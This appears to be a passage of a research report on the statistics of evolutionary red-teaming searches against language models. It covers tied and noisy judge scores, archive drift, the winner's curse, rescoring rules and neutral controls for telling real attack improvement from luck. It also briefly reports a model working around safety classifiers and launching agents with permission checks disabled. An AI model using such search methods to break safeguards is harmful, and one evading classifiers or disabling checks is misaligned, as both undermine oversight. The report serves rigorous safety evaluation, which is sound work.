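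Partial credit helps only if it varies between prompts and predicts eventual success. Mitra's scale has a middle level for partial results, and scores against Claude 3.5 Sonnet plateaued at that level.

Finer scales don't necessarily help either. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 language models rate pairs of responses separately and compared the ratings with GPT-4's preferences. These were ratings of general quality, not harm. Most scores were bunched near the top of the scale, and ties were common. The last column below shows how often a tournament with random tie-breaking would pick the response that GPT-4 preferred:

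| Judge and scale | Preferred response rated higher | Tie | Preferred response rated lower | Tournament picks preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 71% |
| Llama 70B, 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% | 75% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 51% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% | 51% |

With the longer scale, Llama 70B chooses slightly better. InternLM2.5 has half as many ties but chooses no better, because its extra decisions are wrong almost as often as they are right. A judge can also leave most of a many-level scale unused. In the audit by Wan and colleagues, the GPT-4o judge's scores clustered at the two ends.

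Shelar and Desell use a continuous moderation score, which avoids most ties, even between two refusals. But if the score's ranking of refusals is unrelated to how close each prompt came to succeeding, the search drifts faster than it would with ties.

### Stasis and drift

When all scores tie, a population can either freeze or drift, depending on the replacement rule. Mitra's archive replaces a cell's occupant only if the new prompt scores strictly higher. Once all the filled cells hold a score of 0.4, the algorithm discards any new offspring with that score unless they belong in an empty cell. It still chooses parents by tournaments of three, which pick at random when scores are equal, but the offspring replace no existing prompts, so the population freezes instead of undergoing genetic drift, in which families of prompts would grow or shrink by chance.

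If an offspring only had to score at least as high as a cell's occupant to replace it, every tie would lead to a replacement. Suppose an archive has 36 filled cells and the search produces another 750 tied offspring, which land in random cells. On average, each cell's occupant would be replaced about 21 times, and only about two of the original 36 entries would still have descendants. Under the strict rule, which requires a higher score, the archive would not change.

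This difference is easy to overlook. Mouret and Clune write that an offspring in MAP-Elites must outperform the occupant to replace it, and the condition in their pseudocode requires this. But the comment beside that condition also allows replacement when the two perform equally, so two programmers working from the same figure could build one archive that freezes and another that drifts.

A population without an archive, in which offspring replace the whole previous generation, always drifts when scores are flat. *Precise Runtime Analysis for Plateau Functions* (2018) describes an evolutionary algorithm on a plateau of equal scores as performing an unguided random walk. This can be more useful than stasis, because many small changes may lead to a better prompt that no single rewrite of a frozen archive entry would produce. But the intermediate prompts are no better than the ones they replaced.

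How a program breaks ties also matters when it chooses parents. *The quasispecies regime for the simple genetic algorithm with ranking selection* (2014) notes that the way an algorithm ranks equal candidates considerably affects its behaviour. Suppose all the prompts have the same score and the program breaks ties in favour of older entries. In tournaments of three, the oldest prompt would then have about three times the average number of offspring. The lineage record would show one family spreading steadily, as it would under real selection.

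An archive can also get stuck with false successes. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber et al., 2025) reviews methods for archives with noisy scores and describes how "lucky" solutions keep their cells until even luckier ones displace them. With yes/no scores and strict replacement, nothing can displace a flagged prompt. In an archive of 100 cells, with p = 0.001 for every prompt and the judge from the table above, about a third of the cells would hold a flagged prompt after 20 offspring per cell. The ASR calculated from the stored scores would be 34%, while fresh responses to the same prompts would be harmful 0.1% of the time.

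### Does proportionate selection solve the problem?

Tournaments may be the wrong rule for a strict target. A prompt with p = 0.002 succeeds twice as often as one with p = 0.001, and fitness-proportionate selection would give it twice as many offspring on average. With a perfect judge, switching to that rule would raise s from 0.001 to 1.

The objection is right about the relative advantage, but Ne falls to about the number of flagged prompts, as in the earlier comparison of the two rules. In a population of 10,000 where nearly every prompt has p = 0.001, a perfect judge flags about ten prompts per generation, so Ne is about 10 instead of nearly 10,000. The product Ne·s is about 10 under either rule.

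In a population of 30, 97% of generations would contain no flagged prompt, so the algorithm would need another rule for choosing parents. Suppose it leaves the population unchanged until a flag appears, and half the prompts have p = 0.002 and half have p = 0.001. The first flag takes about 22 generations on average, and the flagged prompt becomes the only parent. It has the higher p two times in three, which is better than chance, but the search loses all its other prompts in a single generation.

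This gain depends on almost no false positives. With a false positive rate of 2%, the judge flags 2.2% of responses to the better prompts and 2.1% of responses to the worse ones, so the first flagged prompt belongs to the better half only 51% of the time. *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) points out that proportionate selection also stalls when scores vary too little. When prompts almost always succeed, it barely favors the better ones even with a perfect judge, because a prompt that succeeds 99.9% of the time has only 0.1% more offspring than one that succeeds 99.8% of the time.

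### Why a flat run is weak evidence of safety

If 900 independent queries produce no harmful response, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/900, or 0.33%. A service that received a million such prompts could still give more than 3,000 harmful answers. If the true rate were 0.1%, 900 queries would produce no harmful response 41% of the time.

Even this limit is optimistic, because the queries in an evolutionary run are not independent. A frozen archive keeps producing variants of the same parents. The limit also applies only to the kinds of prompt that the mutation operator tends to produce. When the scores are flat, the search isn't optimising anything, so finding no successful attacks is no stronger evidence than finding none in the same number of unguided attempts. It is weak evidence of what an attacker with a better starting point or a more informative score could achieve.

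Some behaviour that developers care about is rarer still. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or launched other agents with permission checks disabled. Monitoring of internal use found these in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Even at a rate of 0.01%, 900 queries would have only a 9% chance of including a case.

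The judge may also miss harm that does occur. In Biroli's audit, 3 of 96 labelled responses that both classifiers had passed were harmful, counting partial or degraded answers. Both classifiers passed about 95% of the four million responses, so they would have missed about 120,000 harmful ones, compared with about 29,000 that at least one caught. The estimate is rough, since the 95% interval for the harmful share of passed responses runs from 1% to 9%, but it suggests that the target was considerably less strict than its scores implied.

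Munshi and colleagues have better grounds than Mitra for calling a target robust, because none of the four methods they tried on GPT-5-Mini crossed the harm threshold. If their 15,000 evolutionary queries had been independent and correctly judged, the upper limit on the success rate would be 0.02%. But they did not check the two judges against human labels, though they acknowledge that the judges' biases make this check necessary.

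## Why harder selection can favour lucky attacks

When better prompts score only slightly higher than the rest, a search could try to compensate by breeding only from the highest-scoring ones. This works within a single generation. In the earlier example of graded scores, heritability was 0.2 and observed scores had a standard deviation of 0.22. The best score among 30 prompts lies about 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, so breeding only from that prompt raises true quality by 0.2 × 2.04 × 0.22 = 0.09 points on average. Breeding from the best six raises it by 0.06.

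Over many generations, a stricter rule can do worse than a looser one. The offspring of a single parent differ only by what the last rewrite changed, so there is little true variation to select from, but the scores are as noisy as before. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues, 2026) works out when this loss of variation outweighs the gain from stricter selection.

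### The model and its two regimes

In their model, each generation has N offspring. The K offspring with the best scores become parents, and each parent leaves N/K offspring. An offspring's true value is its parent's true value plus a random change, and its score is its true value plus noise. Offspring inherit only the true value. In red-teaming, the random change is the effect of rewriting a prompt. The noise comes from the target's random sampling and any judge errors that offspring don't inherit.

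Two numbers describe a run. The first, μ, is the spread of the inherited changes divided by the spread of the noise, so a small μ means noisy scores. The second, γ, sets the number of parents, K = N^γ, and a smaller γ means stricter selection. With N = 10,000, γ = 0.25 gives 10 parents, γ = 0.5 gives 100, and γ = 0.75 gives 1,000.

In simulations with 100,000 offspring per generation, stricter selection sped up improvement only to a point and then slowed it down. Talyigás and colleagues call the two sides of that point "selection of the fittest" and "selection of the luckiest". In a very large population, the offspring with the highest true value almost always becomes a parent in the first regime and almost never does in the second. They derived the boundary for changes and noise that follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a bell curve:

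γc(μ) = k/(k + 1) · (1 − μ/(2 − kμ))

Here k is 1/μ rounded down. Selection favours the fittest when γ is above γc and the luckiest when γ is below it, and improvement is fastest at γc. If μ is greater than 1, k and γc are both 0, so selection favours the fittest however strict the cut is.

Suppose the noise has three times the spread of the inherited changes, so μ = 1/3. Then k = 3 and γc = ¾ × (1 − ⅓) = ½. With 10,000 offspring, the best number of parents is about 100. If the noise instead has ten times the spread of the inherited changes, γc rises to 9/11 and the best number of parents rises to about 1,900, so it is better to keep more parents when scores are noisier.

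The paper's formulas also show why. The table applies them to μ = 1/3 and N = 10,000, and gives true values relative to the best parent of the previous generation, in multiples of ln N.

| Parents (K) | Offspring per parent | Best offspring | Best offspring chosen as a parent | Score needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

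With ten parents, the best offspring is far better than its parents, but still not good enough to be selected unless the judge overrates it by a large amount. Mediocre offspring are much more numerous, so they receive most of these large errors and take most of the places. With 1,000 parents, the best offspring has a smaller lead over its parents but is good enough to be selected without a lucky score. Improvement is equally fast with 10 and 1,000 parents, and half as fast as with 100.

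Simulations with bell-shaped noise, and a variant with two parents per offspring, showed the same pattern. Talyigás and colleagues call this a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

### What carries over to a population of 30

For N = 30 and μ = 1/3, the formula suggests five or six parents, but this is only a rough guide because the theory describes an infinite population, and finite populations approach that limit very slowly as N grows. In the fittest regime, the error in the predicted speed shrinks in proportion to log(log N)/log N, a ratio that is 0.36 for N = 30, 0.24 for N = 10,000 and still 0.15 for a billion. True values in the model also have no upper limit, whereas a success probability cannot exceed 1.

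A cruder calculation, not taken from the literature, suggests that the qualitative result survives. Rewriting adds variation in true quality every generation, while selection and the small number of parents remove it. The level at which the two balance determines how fast the population improves in the long run. With bell-shaped changes and noise and 30 offspring per generation, the approximate gain per generation, in standard deviations of the rewriting effect, is:

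| Parents | Noise as large as the rewriting effect | Noise 3 times as large | Noise 10 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 15 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

When noise is moderate, breeding from a single prompt slows improvement only a little. When noise is ten times as large as the rewriting effect, ten parents improve more than three times as fast as one. These figures assume that rewriting leaves quality unchanged on average. If rewriting lowered quality by one standard deviation on average, and noise were three times as large as the rewriting effect, a population with one parent would get worse, while a population with five would still improve slightly.

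In the earlier population of 30, half with p = 0.10 and half with p = 0.20, a yes/no judge with J = 0.70 flags about eight prompts, and a flagged prompt belongs to the better half 57% of the time. An algorithm that breeds from only one flagged prompt therefore has a 57% chance of filling the whole population with the better type. If it instead breeds from all the flagged prompts each generation, and offspring inherit p exactly, the better type eventually takes over about 89% of the time. Breeding from only one is stricter but has no offsetting benefit, because all flagged prompts have the same score.

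### Shallow family trees

The model also predicts how closely related the survivors will be. Talyigás and colleagues measure Ne as the average number of generations back to the common ancestor of two random members. In the luckiest regime, Ne is about 1/μ, however large the population. In the fittest regime, it grows as log N times a factor that depends on μ and γ. With μ = 1/3, a population of 10,000 would have an Ne of about 3 with ten parents (the luckiest regime) and about 5 with 1,000 parents (the fittest regime, where the factor is 2γ − 1). If the algorithm chose the parents at random, Ne would be about 10 and 1,000 respectively.

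These predictions are partly borrowed from a related model that Schertzer and Wences (2023) solved exactly in *Relative vs absolute fitness in a population genetics model*. Their model first keeps the fittest offspring, then picks the survivors from these in a random draw weighted by fitness. Talyigás and colleagues argue that the two models behave alike and found good qualitative agreement in simulations, but they did not prove the formulas for their own model. Less noise always speeds up improvement in Schertzer and Wences's model, but not in theirs. Desmarais, Schertzer and Talyigás (2025), in *K-Branching Random Walk with Noisy Selection*, give a rigorous version for another closely related model, in which a large population advances like a wave of fixed shape whose behaviour changes abruptly at a critical selection pressure.

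The regimes differ in the shape of the tree as well as its depth. In a population without selection, lines of descent nearly always merge two at a time. With selection, many can merge at once, because one member's descendants take over quickly. In the luckiest regime this happens every few generations, always near the top of the parents' range of true values. In the fittest regime, most ancestors are good but not the best of their generation, and lines merge when an exceptional member appears, which takes longer in a larger population.

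A shallow tree can therefore occur alongside rapid improvement, which makes it harder to test for drift using lineage records. We also can't infer from a low Ne how noisy the scores were, because at fixed γ, reducing the noise lowers Ne in the luckiest regime but raises it in the fittest. Diversity is therefore lowest near the boundary between the two regimes.

### Choosing one design out of three

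*AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, January 2026) keeps only the top candidate of each generation. It uses a language model to write whole red-teaming programs instead of single prompts. In each of ten generations, the model wrote three programs, and the system tested each on 16 harmful requests. The system then tested the program with the highest attack success rate on 50 requests and added it to an archive that the model read before writing the next three.

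With one parent, γ = 0. When the noise has a larger spread than the inherited changes, the theory places this case in the regime where luck matters most. But the theory is about large populations, and picking the best of three is only mild selection. The archive also keeps every earlier winner, so a new design doesn't have to build on the latest one. The model still suggests comparing the noise in the scores with the real differences between candidates in any such system.

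With 16 requests, the score of a design that succeeds half the time has a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points. If two designs have true success rates of 50% and 60%, and their errors are independent, the better one scores higher about 72% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. For 50% and 80%, the figure is 97%, so a test of this size can reliably detect large improvements but not small ones.

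The results do not suggest that AgenticRed merely drifted, because scores on requests the search never used also rose over the generations, both with the judge that guided the search and with a second judge. When Yuan and colleagues had the language model write one design per generation instead of choosing among three, the best score was 6% lower. Most of the progress therefore seems to have come from the model learning from the archive rather than from selection.

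Five annotators labelled 200 of the attempts and found 52 harmless by majority vote. The judge had wrongly flagged 13 of these as successes, a false positive rate of 25%. Its true positive rate was 93%, so its J, the difference between the two rates, was 0.68.

### The winner's curse

The top candidate's score usually overstates its true quality, because a candidate is more likely to come first when it has been lucky. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If three designs each succeed half the time and are tested on 16 requests, the best score averages about 61%. AgenticRed's second test, on 50 requests, removes most of this error, although its pseudocode allows those 50 to include the first 16.

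Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the average overstatement when each round uses fresh test items:

(1 − h²) · σ · κ

σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains among the candidates, and h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences. κ is the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws, about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. Testing more candidates increases the overstatement, and if they are all equally good, the winner's entire lead is luck.

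The best score in a run's log rises as more prompts are scored, even if the prompts don't improve. Suppose every prompt has a true average score of 0.40 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10. With 30 prompts per generation, the best recorded score will be about 0.60 after the first generation and about 0.72 after 30 generations, so a chart of the best score so far would look like steady learning.

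Hu and Tang measured the effect in systems where a language model rewrites its own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test items that stayed the same throughout. They then scored the final instructions on 600 other items. With 16 test items, the final score on those items overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model and task. With 256, it overstated accuracy by 1 to 5 points. On a task of sorting bank customers' queries, the score on the 16 items rose by 12.5 points, while accuracy on the other items ended 0.6 points below where it started.

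The same problem occurred in GEPA, an evolutionary prompt optimiser that keeps a pool of candidates. With 16 validation items, its reported gain on the banking task was 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2.

Stricter rules for accepting changes did not solve the problem. Hu and Tang tried a rule that accepted a new version only if it passed a significance test. On a question-sorting task, this rule lost 7.4 points of real improvement with a small model and 12.3 with a larger one, because it rejected good changes along with lucky ones. Two more refined rules also did no better than keeping whichever version scored higher. A larger test set increased real gains on that task but not on school mathematics problems.

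### How archives lock in false successes

An inflated score does more damage if the search keeps using it. In Hu and Tang's experiments, each new version had to beat a current version whose own score was partly luck. This can cause what they call "lock-in", in which the lucky score acts as a hidden threshold and the search rejects real improvements that fall below it. With 16 items, later acceptances overstated their gains by 5.2 points, less than the 9.7 predicted by the formula for fresh items. This fits the lock-in explanation, but the experiments did not isolate the cause.

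Archives are especially vulnerable to noisy scores because an entry with a lucky score keeps its cell. Flageat and Cully (2023) note in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* that the final collection of MAP-Elites can consist mostly of such entries.

In the earlier example with yes/no scores, about a third of an archive's cells held a flagged prompt after 20 offspring per cell, and that share grows with more offspring. With an FPR of 0.02 and independent errors, a cell whose challengers produce 100 harmless responses has an 87% chance of at least one false success (1 − 0.98^100).

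Strict replacement, as in Mitra's archive, makes these entries permanent, because even a prompt that really works can only tie with them. Rainbow Teaming's pairwise judge re-evaluates the occupant at every challenge, so a judge error that varies randomly from one scoring to the next doesn't last. A lucky response can still last if the system stores it instead of querying the target again.

### Should a search rescore its incumbents?

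The obvious remedy is to draw and score a fresh response from a cell's current prompt whenever a new prompt challenges it. Ivanova, Antipov and Doerr (2023), in *Larger Offspring Populations Help the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm to Overcome the Noise*, describe such rescoring as common practice, because it stops a single extreme error from having a lasting effect. However, it doubles the number of queries, and a good prompt can get an unluckily low score at each new challenge.

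The second drawback can be severe. Qian, Yu and Zhou (2013), in *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments*, studied an algorithm that keeps a single string of n bits and tries to maximise the number of ones. Noise sometimes flips one bit before the algorithm counts the ones. Without rescoring, the algorithm stays efficient even if noise affects nearly every evaluation, but with rescoring it stays efficient only if the share affected is at most about (log n)/n.

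*Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (Antipov and Doerr, 2024) proves a similar contrast for LeadingOnes, a problem that scores a bit string of length n by the number of ones before its first zero. With rescoring, efficient search requires a noise rate of at most about (log n)/n². Without rescoring, the paper's upper limit on the average running time is only about six times the noise-free limit when half of all evaluations are noisy.

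Antipov and Doerr explain that a search can recover from an inflated score by finding a solution whose true quality is that high. Their result therefore doesn't transfer to a yes/no archive with strict replacement, where no prompt can score higher than a false success. Their argument applies better to a graded judge whose scores stay well below the top of the scale.

An example made up for this report compares three rules for a single cell. Suppose one challenger in 100 works half the time and the others never work. The judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.02, its errors are independent, and the cell starts with a useless prompt.

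| Rule | Queries per challenge | Cell holds a working prompt after 100 challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Never rescore | 1 | 17% |
| Rescore the incumbent at every challenge | 2 | 23% |
| Retest flagged challengers only | 1.12 | 29% |

Under the first rule, 92% of such cells would record a success, but fewer than one in five of those would hold a working prompt. The second rule removes false successes, but it also loses many working prompts, because a prompt that works half the time often fails when a useless challenger is falsely flagged. For the same number of queries, the second rule does no better than never rescoring.

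Under the third rule, the search samples five more responses from the target whenever the judge flags a challenger, and admits the prompt only if the judge flags at least two of them. This adds little computation because flags are rare, and 98% of the admitted prompts work. But rescoring, like any repeated sampling, can't remove inherited judge errors.

Researchers have tried several other ways to handle noisy scores in archives. In adaptive sampling, a method for MAP-Elites, the archive keeps all of an incumbent's past scores, and a challenger can replace the incumbent only if it still scores better after the same number of evaluations. Whenever a challenger fails, the incumbent gets one more evaluation. This protects a good prompt from a single bad result, but Flageat and Cully point out that the method is slow because the evaluations have to run one after another. According to *Fast and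 stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (2020), it can also leave cells empty, because rescoring may show that a solution belongs in another cell and has to be moved.

Flageat and Cully's method, Archive-sampling, re-evaluates the entire archive once per generation. That suits robot simulations, where thousands of trials can run in parallel. With an archive of 100 prompts and 30 offspring per generation, it would raise the number of queries per generation from 30 to 130.

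Producing more offspring per step is another defence. Sudholt (2018) proved in *Analysing the Robustness of Evolutionary Algorithms to Noise* that on LeadingOnes, an algorithm that rescores its parent can tolerate much more noise if it creates at least 3.42 log n offspring per step. In experiments on the bit-counting problem with 1,024 bits, Ivanova and colleagues got the best results under heavy noise with five to ten offspring. If one copy of a good solution gets an unlucky score, another copy can take its place. Language-model rewriting offers less of this protection because it rarely reproduces a prompt unchanged.

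When none of this is feasible, researchers can still correct the gain reported at the end of the search. Hu and Tang scored only the starting and current instructions on 64 items not used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number the search had used with 16 test items. It removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points.

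## How to detect drift from lineage records

A lineage record shows which prompts left descendants, but not whether they did so because of merit, luck or judge error. To tell these apart, we need a baseline, such as a run in which the scores had no influence.

### What to log

For each prompt the search creates, the log should record its text, generation, parents, random seed, the operator that produced it, every response from the target, and every raw score from the judge. The log should also keep the prompts that the algorithm discards, because measuring selection means comparing the prompts that became parents with those that did not. Some systems delete the prompts that did not become parents (*ToxSearch* removes its lowest scorers).

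A raw score is the judge's output before any threshold, penalty or average. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested four generations of Google's Gemma models. The first version of the paper counted every non-refusal as a success, which gave Gemma 3 an attack success rate (ASR) of 68.7%. The November 2026 revision counts only non-refusals that the judge also labelled harmful, which lowers the ASR to 33.7%. Such a recount would be impossible from a log that held only a success flag.

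Saving a random seed is not a substitute for saving the text, because a seed may reproduce the prompt writer's random word choices on a locally run model but usually won't on a commercial service.

A prompt with several parents needs a rule for dividing the credit, such as counting the prompt as half an offspring for each of two parents. Ancestry can be hard to sort out in practice. When Shelar and Desell sorted an archive of 3,139 prompts by topic, they reviewed 1,492 cases by hand because the evidence conflicted, the ancestry was mixed or the topic was new.

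### Why a sweeping lineage proves little

Drift alone can produce the most striking pattern in a lineage record, one family taking over the population. Very unequal numbers of offspring don't show that the scores were meaningful either. In tournaments of two with distinct scores, the top-ranked prompt leaves about two offspring on average whether the judge's scores are meaningful or random, because selection depends only on rank.

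The difference appears one generation later. If the scores were random, the top prompt's two offspring are average competitors and leave about two offspring between them. If the scores were exact and offspring inherit quality in full, they also rank at the top and leave nearly four. (The worked numbers in this section are not from the literature unless a source is named.)

A quick check for drift is the correlation between a prompt's number of offspring and the average number of offspring those offspring produce. If the scores are unrelated to anything inherited, the correlation should be close to zero. A positive correlation shows that success persists along lineages, but either real quality or an inherited judge error can cause this. The check has to measure the offspring's success rather than the parent's own, because a system that stores a prompt's first score may choose a lucky prompt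 as a parent for many generations.

### A neutral control

The strongest test is to repeat the run with the same starting prompts, mutation operator and population size, but with parents chosen at random. This tests the null hypothesis that the judge's scores make no difference to the final population. We draw fresh responses to the final prompts of both runs and score them in the same way. Comparing the best scores recorded during the runs would introduce bias from the winner's curse.

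A control that chooses parents uniformly at random would drift more slowly than the real run, because tournaments with distinct scores lower the effective population size. Shuffling the scores among the prompts of each generation before the tournaments solves this, because it keeps the same pattern of ranks and ties. If survival also depends on the scores, the control has to use the shuffled scores for that too.

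The control is necessary because a language model that rewrites prompts has its own biases. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) studied these biases without selection. They asked a model to mutate a small program that controlled an agent in a grid world, then to mutate the result, and so on for 300 steps, accepting every valid program. The main experiment had 150 such chains, from 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs.

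They measured variety by reducing each program to its structure, ignoring details such as whether the agent turned left or right. In 87% of the chains, over 93% of mutations led back to a structure the chain had already visited. The median chain visited about ten structures. A conventional mutation operator, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, visited about 143 from the same starting points, so the small programming language was not what limited variety.

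The number of structures depended heavily on the instruction's wording. In 30 repeated chains, a request for "exploratory modifications" produced an average of 140 structures, while a request for "a small mutation" produced 1.7. The number also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced only one structure in some chains, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225, although this comparison had only one chain for each combination of model and instruction.

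These were programs in a restricted language, so the figures don't carry over directly to prompts. But Gurkan and colleagues also cite work by Perez and colleagues in which language models repeatedly rewrote text, and properties such as toxicity moved towards equilibrium values. Repeated rewriting could likewise make red-teaming prompts more alike, or raise or lower their scores. A neutral control uses the same mutation operator as the real run, so any such trend appears in both.

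#### Random selection in published studies

No full neutral control for evolutionary red-teaming is known, although one may exist. *GPTFUZZER* (2023) comes close by comparing its full system with a version that chooses parents at random. The system evolves templates that it combines with harmful questions, and its usual rule for choosing parents balances high scores against unexplored branches. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best template succeeded on 60% of questions with this rule and 37% with random choice. The five best templates together succeeded on 87% with the rule and 55% with random choice.

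The paper gives no confidence intervals, but another of its variants gives a rough estimate of the noise. That variant takes parents in rotation, which also ignores the scores, and it reached 29% and 59%. These results differ from those of random choice by 8 and 4 percentage points, while the full system beats random choice by 23 and 32. The scores therefore probably did guide this search. Each template's score combined responses to 100 questions, so it is far more precise than a score based on a single response per prompt, which many other systems use.

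The random version is not fully neutral. A new template joined the pool only if it succeeded on at least one question, so the judge still decided which templates survived. The gap may therefore understate what the scores contributed.

Other red-teaming baselines do not test parent selection on its own. *REPRO* replaced its adaptive choice of attack strategy with a random one, a change that did not involve parents, and succeeded on 4 to 6 fewer harmful requests per target in one run per configuration. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) compared its evolutionary search with prompts drawn at random from an existing collection, using the same budget and 100 repeats. The search did better against every target, but the baseline removed rewriting as well as selection. The prompt writer was instructed to use wording more likely to draw toxic replies, so rewriting alone might explain part of the gain.

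Mitra's Gemma study has a similar baseline of 400 unevolved prompts. These prompts had an ASR between 4.6% and 11.3%, and evolution added 8 to 22 percentage points. However, an archive keeps the best of many attempts in each cell, which would raise its ASR even if the parents had been chosen at random.

*Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (Pan, Zhou and Hu, 2026) reports a cleaner control, outside red-teaming. Language models played Contexto, a game that ranks each guessed word by its closeness in meaning to a hidden target. The algorithm bred from the five best candidates found so far, while the control bred from five random members of the same archive. On one target word, normal selection solved all five runs with a median of 446 guesses, and random selection solved one with a median of 1,828. As in GPTFUZZER, the scores were precise, since the game returns an exact rank.

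Random selection can do about as well as a less reliable selector. *EvoOtter* (2026) evolves tests that reproduce reported software bugs, and one version uses a language model to choose which half of the population to keep. That version did best in the first phase. By the end, when the system also combined tests with each other, keeping a random half did slightly better than using the language model, though a third selection rule beat both.

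#### How many control runs

A single control run is not enough, because drift makes neutral runs differ from one another. A permutation test measures how often randomly relabelling the runs would separate the two groups as clearly as the real labels do. Mitra explains that with three runs in each group, the two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.10. Four runs in each group lower the minimum to 0.03, and five lower it to 0.008. The first version of Mitra's paper reported p-values of about 0.03 for three runs per group because of a faulty routine.

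Those minimums apply only when the groups don't overlap at all. With ten runs per configuration, Shelar and Desell's intervals for the difference between two configurations extended about 0.16 to either side. With that much variation, a comparison of ten real runs with ten control runs would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.23 or more on the 0-to-1 scale, so a smaller benefit could easily go undetected.

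A clear difference from the control shows that the scores influenced the outcome, but not that they were accurate. A search that exploits its judge's errors would also get higher scores than the control from that judge.

### Rescoring parents and offspring

A single run can also provide evidence if we rescore its prompts. The simplest measure, realised heritability, comes from the breeder's equation and equals the response to selection divided by the selection differential. Suppose the chosen parents scored 0.40 above their generation's average, and their offspring score 0.02 above the same average. The realised heritability is 0.02/0.40 = 0.05, so 95% of the parents' apparent advantage has disappeared.

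This number doesn't show where the advantage went. The parents may have been lucky, or they may have been good prompts that rewriting spoiled. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, separates these explanations:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here z is a prompt's quality, w is its number of offspring, and Δz is the average quality of its offspring minus its own. Bars denote averages, and E is the average over all prompts. The first term is the effect of selection, which is positive if better prompts leave more offspring. The second is the effect of transmission, which is the change in quality caused by rewriting.

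The equation holds for any measure of z, so the choice of measure matters. If z is the score that the algorithm used to choose parents, the first term includes their luck, and the second term includes the loss of that luck. Fresh responses and fresh scores avoid this. In the example, suppose the parents score only 0.05 above the average when rescored:

| | Original scores | Fresh scores |
|---|---|---|
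| Selection (parents minus population) | +0.40 | +0.05 |
| Transmission (offspring minus parents) | −0.38 | −0.03 |
| Change in population average | +0.02 | +0.02 |

Both columns add up to the same change. The fresh scores show that 0.35 of the original advantage was luck and that rewriting removed more than half of the rest.

The null hypothesis is that offspring numbers are unrelated to fresh scores. To test it, we can shuffle the offspring numbers among the prompts of each generation many times and count how often the covariance is as large as the observed one. We can check the transmission term against a neutral control, whose parents are no better than average. If the control's offspring score 0.03 below the previous generation, rewriting probably lowers scores by about that much in the real run too.

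Pan and colleagues measured the same two quantities, selection differential and inheritance, to test whether selection made the models' reports about themselves more accurate. They compared selected and discarded candidates within the same run, generation and range of parent ranks, and found that the selected candidates' reports were not detectably more accurate. Across 1,018 parent-offspring pairs, the correlation in one measure of accuracy was −0.02. Without a detectable effect on either quantity, selection had no measurable way to improve that trait, even though it improved the search.

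One generation is rarely enough for this test. If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.10, random choice of 30 parents shifts the average by about 0.018, almost as much as the response of 0.02 in the example. Over 30 generations, steady responses of 0.02 would add up to 0.60, while random shifts would typically add up to only about 0.10. Breeders therefore often divide the total response over many generations by the total selection differential. Calculating this ratio separately for early and late generations is also useful, because selection may stop working partway through a run.

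Detecting a real advantage can also require many fresh responses. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.22, detecting an advantage of 0.05 takes about 300 responses from the parents and 300 from the population as a whole. With yes/no verdicts and a flag rate of about 25%, it takes about 1,200 from each.

Rescoring with the same judge removes the effect of lucky scores but not the judge errors that offspring inherit. If the parents' apparent advantage remains when the original judge rescores them but disappears when humans label them, the search has selected for something other than harm.

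### The frequency increment test

When new responses are unavailable, for instance because the provider has withdrawn the target, the log still shows how each family's share of the population changed. *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series* (Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin, 2013) introduced the frequency increment test for this kind of data. The test checks whether a share rises or falls more consistently than drift would explain, and it doesn't require the effective population size.

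If x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on are a family's shares at generations t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on, the test rescales each change:

Yᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁) / √(2xᵢ₋₁(1 − xᵢ₋₁)(tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁))

Drift moves a share most when it is near 50%, and the division compensates for this. Under the null hypothesis of pure drift, the rescaled changes are independent and approximately normal, with a mean of zero and equal variance. A t-test can then check whether their mean differs from zero. The test needs at least three time points because two give only one change, which is not enough to estimate the variance.

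Suppose a family in a population of 30 has 6, 8, 11, 12, 16 and 18 members in six successive generations. The test gives t = 4.9 and p = 0.008. Another family has 6, 6, 5, 17, 18 and 18 members, perhaps because the run restarted from a few prompts. It also grows from 20% to 60% of the population, but the test gives t = 1.0 and p = 0.38. Steady growth is harder to explain by chance than a single large jump, which could equally come from strong drift.

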